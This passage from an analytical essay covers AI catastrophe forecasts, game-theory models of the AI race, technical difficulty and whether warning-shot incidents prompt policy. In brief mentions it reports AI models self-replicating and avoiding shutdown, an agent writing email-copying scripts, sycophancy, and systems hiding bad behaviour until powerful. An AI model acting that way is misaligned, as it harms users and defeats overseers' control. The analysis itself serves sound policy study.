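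The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds, but even the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. That question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the sceptics' forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the worried group's.

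Despite their low number, the sceptics still saw a substantial long-term risk from AI. They gave a 30% chance to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population, compared with 40% from the worried group. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention after the release of GPT-4. Their forecasts therefore already included part of society's response.

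The institute has since run regular surveys of a larger panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers answers from May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2050, the estimates were 1% and 5%.

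Those eight points show that experts think the pace of progress matters, but they are a poor guide to what a halt would achieve, because the experts were not forecasting the effect of a policy. Progress may be slow because the methods have stopped working, and then nobody can build the dangerous systems. If governments imposed the slowdown, the methods would still work and someone might use them in secret. A deliberate slowdown could also do more good than an accidental one if researchers used the time well.

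Slow progress would also mean giving up some benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the panel's next survey, in which forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that cannot currently be eradicated.

The panel's other answers support part of Ben's view. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters wrote that they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed a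 tenth of humanity. For them, a low forecast of catastrophe depends on governments reacting, as David's did.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute started asking AI models the same kind of question. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. At launch, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the population by the end of 2030, and a 12.3% chance by 2100. The human experts gave 0.3% and 5%.

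AIRO also provides conditional forecasts. Each model predicts how capable the best AI system will be in six months, as measured by an index run by the research organisation Epoch AI. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming that capabilities reach the 75th percentile of its prediction. This assumption multiplied the forecast for 2030 by 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with the human panel, the condition doesn't specify what caused the AI progress.

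An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is some reason to take the dashboard seriously. But the models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and accuracy on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100, for AI models and people alike.

Forecasts of the risk under different policies would be more useful here, and they are only beginning to appear. The Forecasting Research Institute published some preliminary ones in a paper alongside the dashboard. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has worked with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, to get forecasters and subject experts to start identifying the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

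### Which estimates are low

The table gives the main estimates in basis points where they compare two cases. Some of the relative reductions are calculated from the published figures. The calculation for Sempere's estimate assumes that existential risk is currently 15%.

| Who gave the estimate | What it compares | Outcome | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linch | Nothing; it is a price of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point | Existential catastrophe | None given | None given |
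| Sempere | The AI safety community's work so far with no such work | Existential catastrophe | 1 to 200 basis points | Under 0.1% to about 12% |
| Rethink Priorities | A project costing $8 billion to $20 billion with no project | Existential catastrophe | 60 basis points | Not given |
| 44 AI risk researchers | A vast research programme with the research people will really do | Drastic loss of the future's value | 2,000 basis points | About two thirds |
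| 272 AI experts | Cost-effective mitigations with business as usual | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | About 1,000 basis points | About 45% |
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Safeguards with no safeguards, once AI helps half of non-experts make influenza | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 85 basis points | 68% |
| Expert panel | Slow AI progress with rapid progress | Death of over 10% of people, caused by AI, by 2100 | 800 basis points | 80% |
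| Four AI models | AI progress as expected with faster progress | Death of at least 10% of people, caused by AI, by 2030 | About 20 basis points | About 30% |

Only the estimates from Sempere, Rethink Priorities and the 44 researchers concern outcomes similar enough to compare in basis points, though the researchers' "drastic loss" is more open to interpretation. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion loss by one basis point matters far less than cutting the chance of extinction by the same amount. The biology estimate can't be multiplied by a hundred to cover a century, because it describes a single year under assumed conditions. Converting Linch's price into basis points requires a budget and the assumption that somebody can deliver at that price.

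The estimates for individual projects, researchers and charities are low in absolute terms, as one would expect of small contributions to a large problem.

The sceptics from the 2023 project would also report small absolute reductions, but only because their baseline is so low. One of them still saw a point in acting, remarking that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

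The low end of Sempere's guess about the AI safety community is more worrying because it covers a whole field. It is that all the community's work so far has removed a single basis point of risk. Someone who believes that has reason to doubt that more of the same work will help much. But this is one person's guess, and its upper end is 200 times higher.

When people estimate how much governments, companies or a huge research effort could together reduce AI risk, they mostly give relative reductions of around half or more. The largest estimates rest on generous assumptions, such as safeguards already being in force, and most of them concern harms well short of existential catastrophe, which may be harder to prevent. None of the estimates measures the effect of halting AI development. Still, these surveys give little support to the view that nothing humanity does could change the risk much.

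### Whether such numbers deserve any weight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of this kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in October 2026, they argue that the numbers are not based on any validated model or method.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has comparable records for extinction by AI. The usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are no help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics, but there is no such theory for AI, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and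 Kapoor write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for the evidence and would not be impressed by the number.

They object on grounds of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "forecasters said 10%" is not one. They don't object to private organisations using such forecasts, so a foundation can use Linch's price without contradicting them, but a government that wants to halt AI development has to meet a higher standard. They also favour numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

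Absolute reductions in risk are especially hard to estimate, because each is the difference between two of these probabilities, and no forecaster can reliably distinguish 20% from 19.99%. But people can sometimes judge a relative reduction without knowing the baseline. For example, inspectors could send fake orders to DNA companies and count how many get through. The count would be evidence of how well screening works, whether the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% or 3%. Sempere recommends estimating intermediate results like this, and suggests comparing people who narrowly won a place on a training programme with people who narrowly missed one. Such evidence covers only one step towards preventing a catastrophe, but it does not depend on anyone's intuition about extinction.

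In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger responds to doubts about forecasting by arguing that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts. He says that legislators debating extinction risk are assuming some probability, and that they can argue about it more productively if they write it down. He compares the surveys to those that have tracked expectations about inflation since the 1960s, though the comparison is limited because inflation forecasts can be checked against monthly figures. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. He also concedes that policymakers find an analyst's explanation easier to use than an unexplained number, and his critics largely agree with him on this.

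The same answer applies to effectiveness, and to doing nothing. Suppose the US government rejects an AI safety rule because it would cost $1 billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point would save 34,000 American lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at the value per life that US agencies use. The government is therefore acting as though the rule would lower the risk by less than about 0.003 basis points. It may be right, but that is a strong opinion about how little the rule would do, and no validated method supports it either.

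Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the same calculation would justify spending $1 billion on defences against aliens, if those defences had even a tiny chance of saving everyone. That is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone. The government also needs an account of how the rule would prevent a catastrophe, and critics need to be able to test parts of it. The break-even figure is then useful because people only have to judge whether the effect is plausibly larger than 0.003 basis points, instead of estimating its exact size, which can't be done.

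## Why a large risk might be hard to reduce

People might expect efforts to reduce AI risk to change little for several reasons. Competition may push AI developers to keep going despite their fears. The technical problem may be so hard that only a halt to development would help. Any one organisation may be too small to matter, or may do as much harm as good. Or there may be little danger to remove, because AI is safer than people think or because its developers will fix the problems anyway. Each reason needs its own answer, and no one can consistently hold them all.

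### Competition

A developer who stops may only hand the lead to a rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models this worry mathematically and finds that if a disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it, its size has no effect on whether they race.

In the model, two sides such as the United States and China can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work humans can. The AGI may be aligned, meaning that it does what people want, or it may cause a global catastrophe. The side that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

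- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of an aligned AGI, π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, and S is the follower's share of the benefits. D is the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I is what the leader pays to deploy. To find when a side would rather lead than follow, Tan sets the two payoffs equal:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D

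The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is on both sides of the equation and cancels. That leaves:

V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

If AGI is worth more than this, each side would rather lead than follow. The harm from a catastrophe, D, doesn't affect this choice because the follower suffers the same catastrophe as the leader.

Suppose that AGI is worth 20, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being aligned, and that the follower gets none of the benefits. The table compares a disaster in which each side loses 100 with one in which each side loses 1,000.

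| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −14 | −194 |
| Follower's payoff | −20 | −200 |
| Gain from leading instead of following | 6 | 6 |
| AGI value above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| AGI value above which the leader expects a profit | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Both sides would get zero if nobody deployed. Yet each would rather go first and lose 14 than come second and lose 20, and making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change that difference. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values in which going first is better than coming second but still loses on average. It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 with the smaller disaster, and up to 262.5 with the larger one.

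Only the size of the disaster cancels out. The race does slow a little if a disaster seems more likely, because a misaligned AGI wins nothing for the side that builds it. If the chance of alignment were 50% instead of 80%, AGI would have to be worth 20 rather than 12.5 before either side preferred to lead.

This is a problem for Ben, who hopes that a frightening incident would stop the race. If an incident convinces everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, D rises, but Tan concludes that the race would carry on as before. On this view, an incident would stop the race only if it led governments to change what the two sides stand to gain or lose.

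### Testing the race model

Tan lists the assumption that both sides lose equally as a limitation, but the cancellation only requires that each side lose as much when it follows as when it leads. Extinction meets that condition because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, the risk falls on everyone regardless of who develops the technology first. Smaller accidents often don't meet it. For example, a company whose AI system shut down a power grid would face lawsuits that its rivals wouldn't. Developers may therefore have a stronger selfish reason to prevent a blackout than to prevent extinction.

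Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already argued that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. If the follower received a quarter of the benefits, AGI would have to be worth 25 before leading was better than following. It is worth only 20 in the example, so each side would prefer to come second. If the follower received half, neither side would ever want to lead, because the follower would get the same benefits without paying for them.

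Fear can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a side thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. It then believes that going first lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points. If avoiding a disaster is worth 100 to it, that reduction is worth 5, and AGI has to be worth only 6.25 for going first to be better than following. If avoiding a disaster is worth 1,000, the reduction is worth 50, and the side would go first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan thinks that Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have all justified their companies' work this way. After an incident, each developer might conclude that the others can't be trusted and hurry to beat them.

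One of Tan's two suggestions for changing the payoffs is to make the leader pay a private penalty if its AGI proves misaligned. In the example, the leader has a 20% chance of paying, so a penalty above 30 would outweigh the gain of 6 from going first. The penalty would have to be 200, twice the loss from global ruin (D), to prevent deployment until the two sides together would benefit from it. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much in advance.

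A smaller deposit than the formula gives might be enough. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI is misaligned, whereas the scheme Tan describes would confiscate a deposit from anyone who deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. A guaranteed loss of 40 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be a fifth of the size.

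The other remedy is to share the benefits. In Tan's model, giving the follower 40% of them would delay deployment as much as a penalty of 200. Developers could promise this in advance through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AI. But someone has to enforce the agreement. Sharing is most needed when the winner is as dominant as Tan assumes, and it is also hardest to guarantee then, because such a winner could keep everything.

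### What each side expects of the other

A more serious weakness of the race model is that each side compares going first only with coming second, as if its rival were certain to deploy. If a side could count on its rival to hold back, waiting would give it zero, which is better than losing 14.

Tan doesn't include the chance that the rival holds back, but it is easy to add. Call it s. When the follower gets none of the benefits, a side that can deploy first should do so only if:

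πV − I > s(1 − π)D

In the example, the left side is 6. When D is 100, the right side is 20 times s, so waiting is better if a side thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to wait too. When D is 1,000, that chance only has to be more than 3%. The cancellation is exact only when s is zero. Otherwise, the worse the disaster, the less each side needs to trust the other in order to wait.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar conclusion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. Being first is worth A and being second B, and a country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a probability x of being first. The countries are trapped if:

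(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the shared cost is 30, each country prefers to do whatever the other does. Restraint is then stable once both expect it, but so is acceleration, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways for countries to check on each other.

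They also let the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. If careful development benefits the countries more than acceleration until then, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach while AGI still seems some way off.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk has to be before mutual restraint becomes stable. If losing control of AI is as bad as winning the race is good, the risk must exceed 50%. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. By this calculation, Anna and Ben's 20% could support an agreement. One commenter objects that a leader who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age might value winning so highly that they would accept much more risk.

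Tan responds that the RAND model describes countries before they start racing, and that once the race is under way, each side expects the other to accelerate. That may be true, but the algebra can't establish what AI developers believe. Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to postpone training by at least six weeks suggests that developers sometimes slow down without a rival's promise to do the same, though a six-week delay may barely reduce a developer's lead.

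Better information about rivals would help up to a point. Tan expects a side to take its time over safety if it can see that its rival is years from AGI. But a side that sees its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the whole problem a "trust dilemma", which seems a better name than "prisoner's dilemma" when the risk is large. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

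Coming second can also be better than it is in Tan's race model, where the follower can't do anything to make the leader safer. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives an example in which unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent spends nothing on safety. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half of the benefit of its safety work passes to the opponent. This is still the player's best choice in the example, because a safer opponent is worth more to it than a chance of winning with an unsafe system.

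### Technical difficulty

Even if developers cooperated, they might not know how to make powerful AI safe. Barnett and Scher, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people while understanding little about how those systems work.

They compare four broad futures. They rate the risk of losing control as high if governments regulate lightly or if the US government runs a national AI project, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and low only if countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them. These ratings are their own judgement, but they show why someone could think that nearly every policy under discussion is almost useless and one is extremely valuable.

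Suppose alignment needs ten years of research, but competition leaves time for only two. A rule that delays AGI by six months would then achieve nothing, even combined with four others like it. An eight-year halt would remove the whole danger if researchers used the time well. Someone who believes this will give very low estimates of how much ordinary safety work reduces the risk, while still thinking the risk can be reduced.

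Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so even a short delay could help. Suppose the time needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 years. Extending the research from two years to two and a half then raises the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 12.5%. If unfinished research means catastrophe, the six-month delay reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Someone confident that the work will take at least 20 years could still consider the delay worthless, so the disagreement is about whether there is a reasonable chance that the problem is nearly solved. The 272 experts who expected cheap measures to halve many AI risks were mostly rating harms smaller than extinction, which may be possible to reduce without solving alignment.

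Small measures could also matter as preparation for larger ones. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI before they decide whether to stop it. For example, a halt might fail without a register of advanced chips, even if the register might do nothing by itself to prevent a catastrophe. The register's value would then depend on how likely governments are to order a halt.

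A halt wouldn't be enough on its own. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, and they think the research it would make time for might take decades. If governments lifted the halt before researchers understood how to control AI, most of the danger would return.

### One actor's small share

Anna's own reason for pessimism may be that her organisation is a tiny part of a large effort. Returns also diminish, as they do in Jones's model. Tan builds this into the race model by assuming that after a period τ of safety research, the chance of success is:

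π(τ) = 1 − exp(−λτ)

Here λ sets how fast researchers learn. Suppose each year of research by the whole field halves the remaining chance of failure, so it falls to 50% after one year and 6.25% after four. An organisation that adds 1% of a year's work lowers the chance of failure by about 0.35 percentage points after the first year, but by only about 0.04 percentage points after the fourth.

But diminishing returns can't explain why a large risk would be hard to reduce. In the formula, the same amount of extra work cuts the remaining risk by about 0.7% at every stage, so its benefit shrinks only because the remaining risk shrinks. If the risk is still large after years of research, the reason is technical difficulty, either because researchers are learning slowly or because research can't remove some of the risk.

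The argument from scale also applies to delays. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thinks that even a year could be worth a lot. Some of the world's eight billion people could do useful work in that time, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 was spreading. Grace suspects that people treat any temporary delay as no delay at all.

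Grace also objects to the way people use the word "we", because a strategy that is useless for one group may work for another. Suppose the United States would pass laws to slow AI but fears that China would carry on. China is then in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, but admits having little evidence. If the guess is even roughly right, the average person's share of the effort is a poor guide to what someone who can reach those ten people might achieve.

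### Uncertain sign

An effort to reduce risk may increase it. Grace traces one version of this worry to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. His concern is that if people who care about safety slow down the developers who listen to them, the developers who don't listen are more likely to build advanced AI first.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to build AGI first. The careful one would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it got there first, and the careless one would have a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. A new rule then binds only the careful developer and lowers its chance of being first from 50% to 30%. Even if the rule made that developer perfectly safe, the overall risk would rise to 21%, because the careless developer would have a 70% chance of being first.

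By contrast, a rule that bound both developers and cut each one's failure rate by a quarter, without changing who was likely to win, would reduce the overall risk to 15%. So reformers need to ask whom a measure binds and whether work can move elsewhere. The danger of moving work to careless developers is a good argument against one-sided restrictions and also an argument for wider ones.

Some people think faster progress now might be safer, because steady progress could make it harder for one developer to leap ahead. Safety research may also work better on more advanced systems, in which case developers should save any delay for later. Grace finds these arguments plausible but thinks each could favor either speeding up or slowing down. They don't justify treating speed as the safe default, since someone who is unsure whether slowing down helps should be equally unsure whether carrying on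 does.

Some also worry that regulators don't understand AI well enough to write good rules. Grace replies that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work, and that ignorant regulators unintentionally slow things down every day. This is fairly convincing if the goal is only delay, but much less so if the rules must slow careful and careless developers equally.

### Little danger left to remove

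A sceptic can give a low estimate of how much further work would reduce AI risk without thinking that the risk is hard to reduce. The danger may already be small, as the forecasters who put it at 0.12% believe. Or it may be large in principle, but developers will fix it in the ordinary course of business because customers don't want AI systems that disobey them. If developers would remove 95% of a 20% risk unprompted, one percentage point would be left for everyone else to work on.

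The argument from ordinary business conflicts with the argument from competition. In the first, commercial pressure makes developers more careful, whereas in the race model, pressure to be first makes them less careful. Both can be true, but of different problems. Customers notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers, and its developer loses money until it improves. But customers can't notice that a system would behave badly only once it was powerful enough to get away with it.

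*Will there be warning shots?* doubts that AI developers are properly fixing even the visible problems. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers were able to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe because they understood every part of the spacecraft. According to the supplement, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. One example it gives is sycophancy, in which AI models flatter users and agree with them. This was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

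A sceptic could answer that making a fault rare is often good enough. People can lower the dose of a medicine to reduce a side effect without understanding exactly why it occurs. This approach works if each failure does limited damage, but not if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such a system is possible and whether its developers would get a second chance. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 don't settle this. A sceptic can see them as companies correcting their mistakes, while a pessimist can point out that the mistakes happened even though the companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid them.

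Grace offers a more hopeful version of the idea that the problem might solve itself. Almost everyone avoids eating sand without needing a treaty, because they know it is bad for them. If building a certain kind of AI would very probably kill its builders too, preventing it might mostly require making sure they know this. The argument is weaker when builders think they have a good chance of surviving and winning, as many do.

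### Grace's case that nobody had tried

Grace wrote in December 2022 that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. They had spent about fifteen years on the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a perfectly good superintelligent AI. When that proved hard, they rejected slowing AI down because it would require coordinating a lot of people. Grace accuses them of having a "can't do attitude" towards coordination while being enthusiastic about hard technical problems. If Yudkowsky had judged technical safety by the same standard in 2005, Grace says, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

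Grace cites other technologies as evidence that restraint is possible. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning people or editing their genes, without a formal agreement and even though doing so might make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Economic incentives can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

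These examples show that people can leave a valuable technology alone for decades. They are weaker evidence about a race in which the winner might dominate everyone else, because no country expected a strep vaccine to give it that kind of power. Grace could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is a good idea, tentatively guesses that some are, and mainly wants people to think about it. Part of the complaint is now out of date, because by late 2026 even Amodei was arguing for a slower pace.

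Grace's argument still matters because low expectations can be self-fulfilling. If people think that slowing AI is hopeless, few will work on it, and governments will have no tested plans to adopt. Other people will then take the lack of progress as evidence that the problem is hopeless, though it would be good evidence only if people had tried for a long time and failed.

In a race, beliefs can confirm themselves even more directly. In the earlier example, where a disaster costs 100, each side should wait if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other will wait. If both think the chance is 20%, both will try to deploy first, confirming their distrust. If both think it is 40%, with the same technology, prize and disaster, both will wait, confirming their trust.

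Technical difficulty, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people believe about it. If alignment needs 30 years of research, believing that it needs five won't make it any easier. Pessimism can still do harm by discouraging people from finding out how hard the problem is. People who think AI risk is intractable because of competition should be less confident than those who think so for technical reasons, because their expectations of others help keep the competition going.

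## When an incident leads to drastic policy

A race is easier to stop if each side expects the other to stop. An incident could change those expectations quickly, because both sides hear about it at the same time and each knows that the other has heard. So Ben has some reason to hope that a frightening accident would lead governments to act. But most accidents don't lead to drastic policy, and political scientists have spent about forty years trying to explain why a few do.

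### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, mainly for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory behind the term, in which Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately. One contains problems competing for attention, another policies that people have already worked out, and the third politics, such as who holds power and what officials think the public wants. When the streams meet, governments can make large changes. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity.

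Suppose an AI system causes a national blackout. If a legislator already has a bill to license large training runs, and the governing party thinks voters want action, the bill could pass within weeks. Without the bill, legislators might spend those weeks arguing about what to do. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon's warning that people who miss a policy window have to wait for the next one.

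Kingdon's term "focusing event" was too loose to measure. Birkland used a stricter definition in *After Disaster* to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get.

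A focusing event is not always a warning shot. A hurricane can dominate the news for a month without making anyone think that a far worse one could end civilisation. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't, such as when an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy emails but never ran them. A near miss is a warning shot only for people who conclude that another attempt might succeed and do far more damage.

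Harm can also build up without any single event. If AI-assisted fraud grew by 3% a month, it would double in two years, but no particular month would make the news. DeLeo and colleagues think gradual harm and sudden events lie on a continuum. Covid-19 was not sudden by Birkland's standard, because American health officials were organising a response in early January 2020, while most newspaper readers heard little about the virus until February or March. Milestones such as 100,000 deaths then made the rising numbers feel like one event. Slower problems give officials time to prepare. Avian flu, for example, infected few people over several years, and American policymakers used the time to revisit vaccine liability laws.

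The attention a problem gets depends on more than the harm it has done. DeLeo and colleagues compared quarterly case counts for several new diseases from 1995 to 2020 with entries mentioning them in the *Congressional Record*, which prints congressional debates. About eight extra human cases of avian flu were associated with roughly a third more entries. For Covid-19, about 1.7 million extra cases were associated with a rise of almost 70%, by their estimate. Avian flu probably got so much attention per case because people feared what it might become. An AI incident with few victims could alarm legislators for the same reason.

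However, policy often stays the same even when an issue reaches the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this as a challenge for Kingdon's theory. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but rarely change the law, partly because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. Those who want to contain it can gain a lot by delaying, since alarm fades while the downsides of acting become clearer. AI companies that opposed a halt could therefore call for a long inquiry rather than try to win the argument in the first week.

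### Eight conditions for a warning shot to work

In August 2026, analysts who share the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that AI development should halt listed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action:

- Likely: the incident has to happen at all.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent a catastrophe.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
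- Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people already thought possible.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development, instead of persuading them to invest more.
- Response available: somebody has a workable policy ready and is in a position to promote it.

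People disagree even about the first condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a serious AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than not. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once guessed only a 12% chance of a sudden AI disaster at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the September 11 attacks, but stressed that the number was unstable. Some other researchers expect plenty of obvious misbehaviour, such as AI systems embezzling money or threatening their users, because flawed systems will try things they can't do successfully.

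The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy attempts first. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might not connect it to superintelligence. Both sides could be right, since clumsy systems might cause many incidents without persuading people that later systems are dangerous.

If each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 17%. But they are not independent, because an incident terrible enough to be visceral would often be unexpected too. History also suggests that not every condition is essential. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, yet the accident contributed to a drastic change in American nuclear power. The list is more useful for finding reasons a particular incident might not lead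 to drastic policy than for calculating the probability that it will.

### A pandemic and an attack on infrastructure

The table applies the first seven conditions to two incidents that people often propose as warning shots. It leaves out the eighth, having a policy ready, because that depends on preparation and not on the incident.

| Condition | Pandemic started with AI's help | Attack on infrastructure with AI's help |
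|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Very likely |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash against AI | Unlikely | Doubtful |

A pandemic would be shocking, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Researchers still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and nobody has settled where the 1918 flu began. Even if researchers proved that someone had made a virus deliberately, the virus might show no sign that a chatbot had helped. The chatbot's developer could search its records, but the public would learn of the chatbot's role only if the developer had kept the conversation, recognised it as dangerous and was willing to admit what had happened. A careful attacker could split the questions between several accounts, or use a model that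 runs on a private computer.

A severe pandemic might also come too late to help. Governments could spend years dealing with it while AI companies carried on almost as before, and by then development might have passed the point of no return.

People might also demand more powerful AI, since AI would probably help to design the vaccines and companies could argue that the world needed stronger systems to defend itself. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, companies might, according to the book's supplement, blame the model for being too stupid to notice and offer to build a smarter one.

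The reaction to an attack on infrastructure seems to depend more on how much it disrupts people's routines than on how sophisticated it is. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

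Such attacks are also becoming familiar. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, although nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. If attacks get slightly worse each year, people may never decide that things have gone too far. It should be easier to tell whether AI was involved in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. For example, when attackers stole data from nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they rewrote their code showed that AI was helping them.

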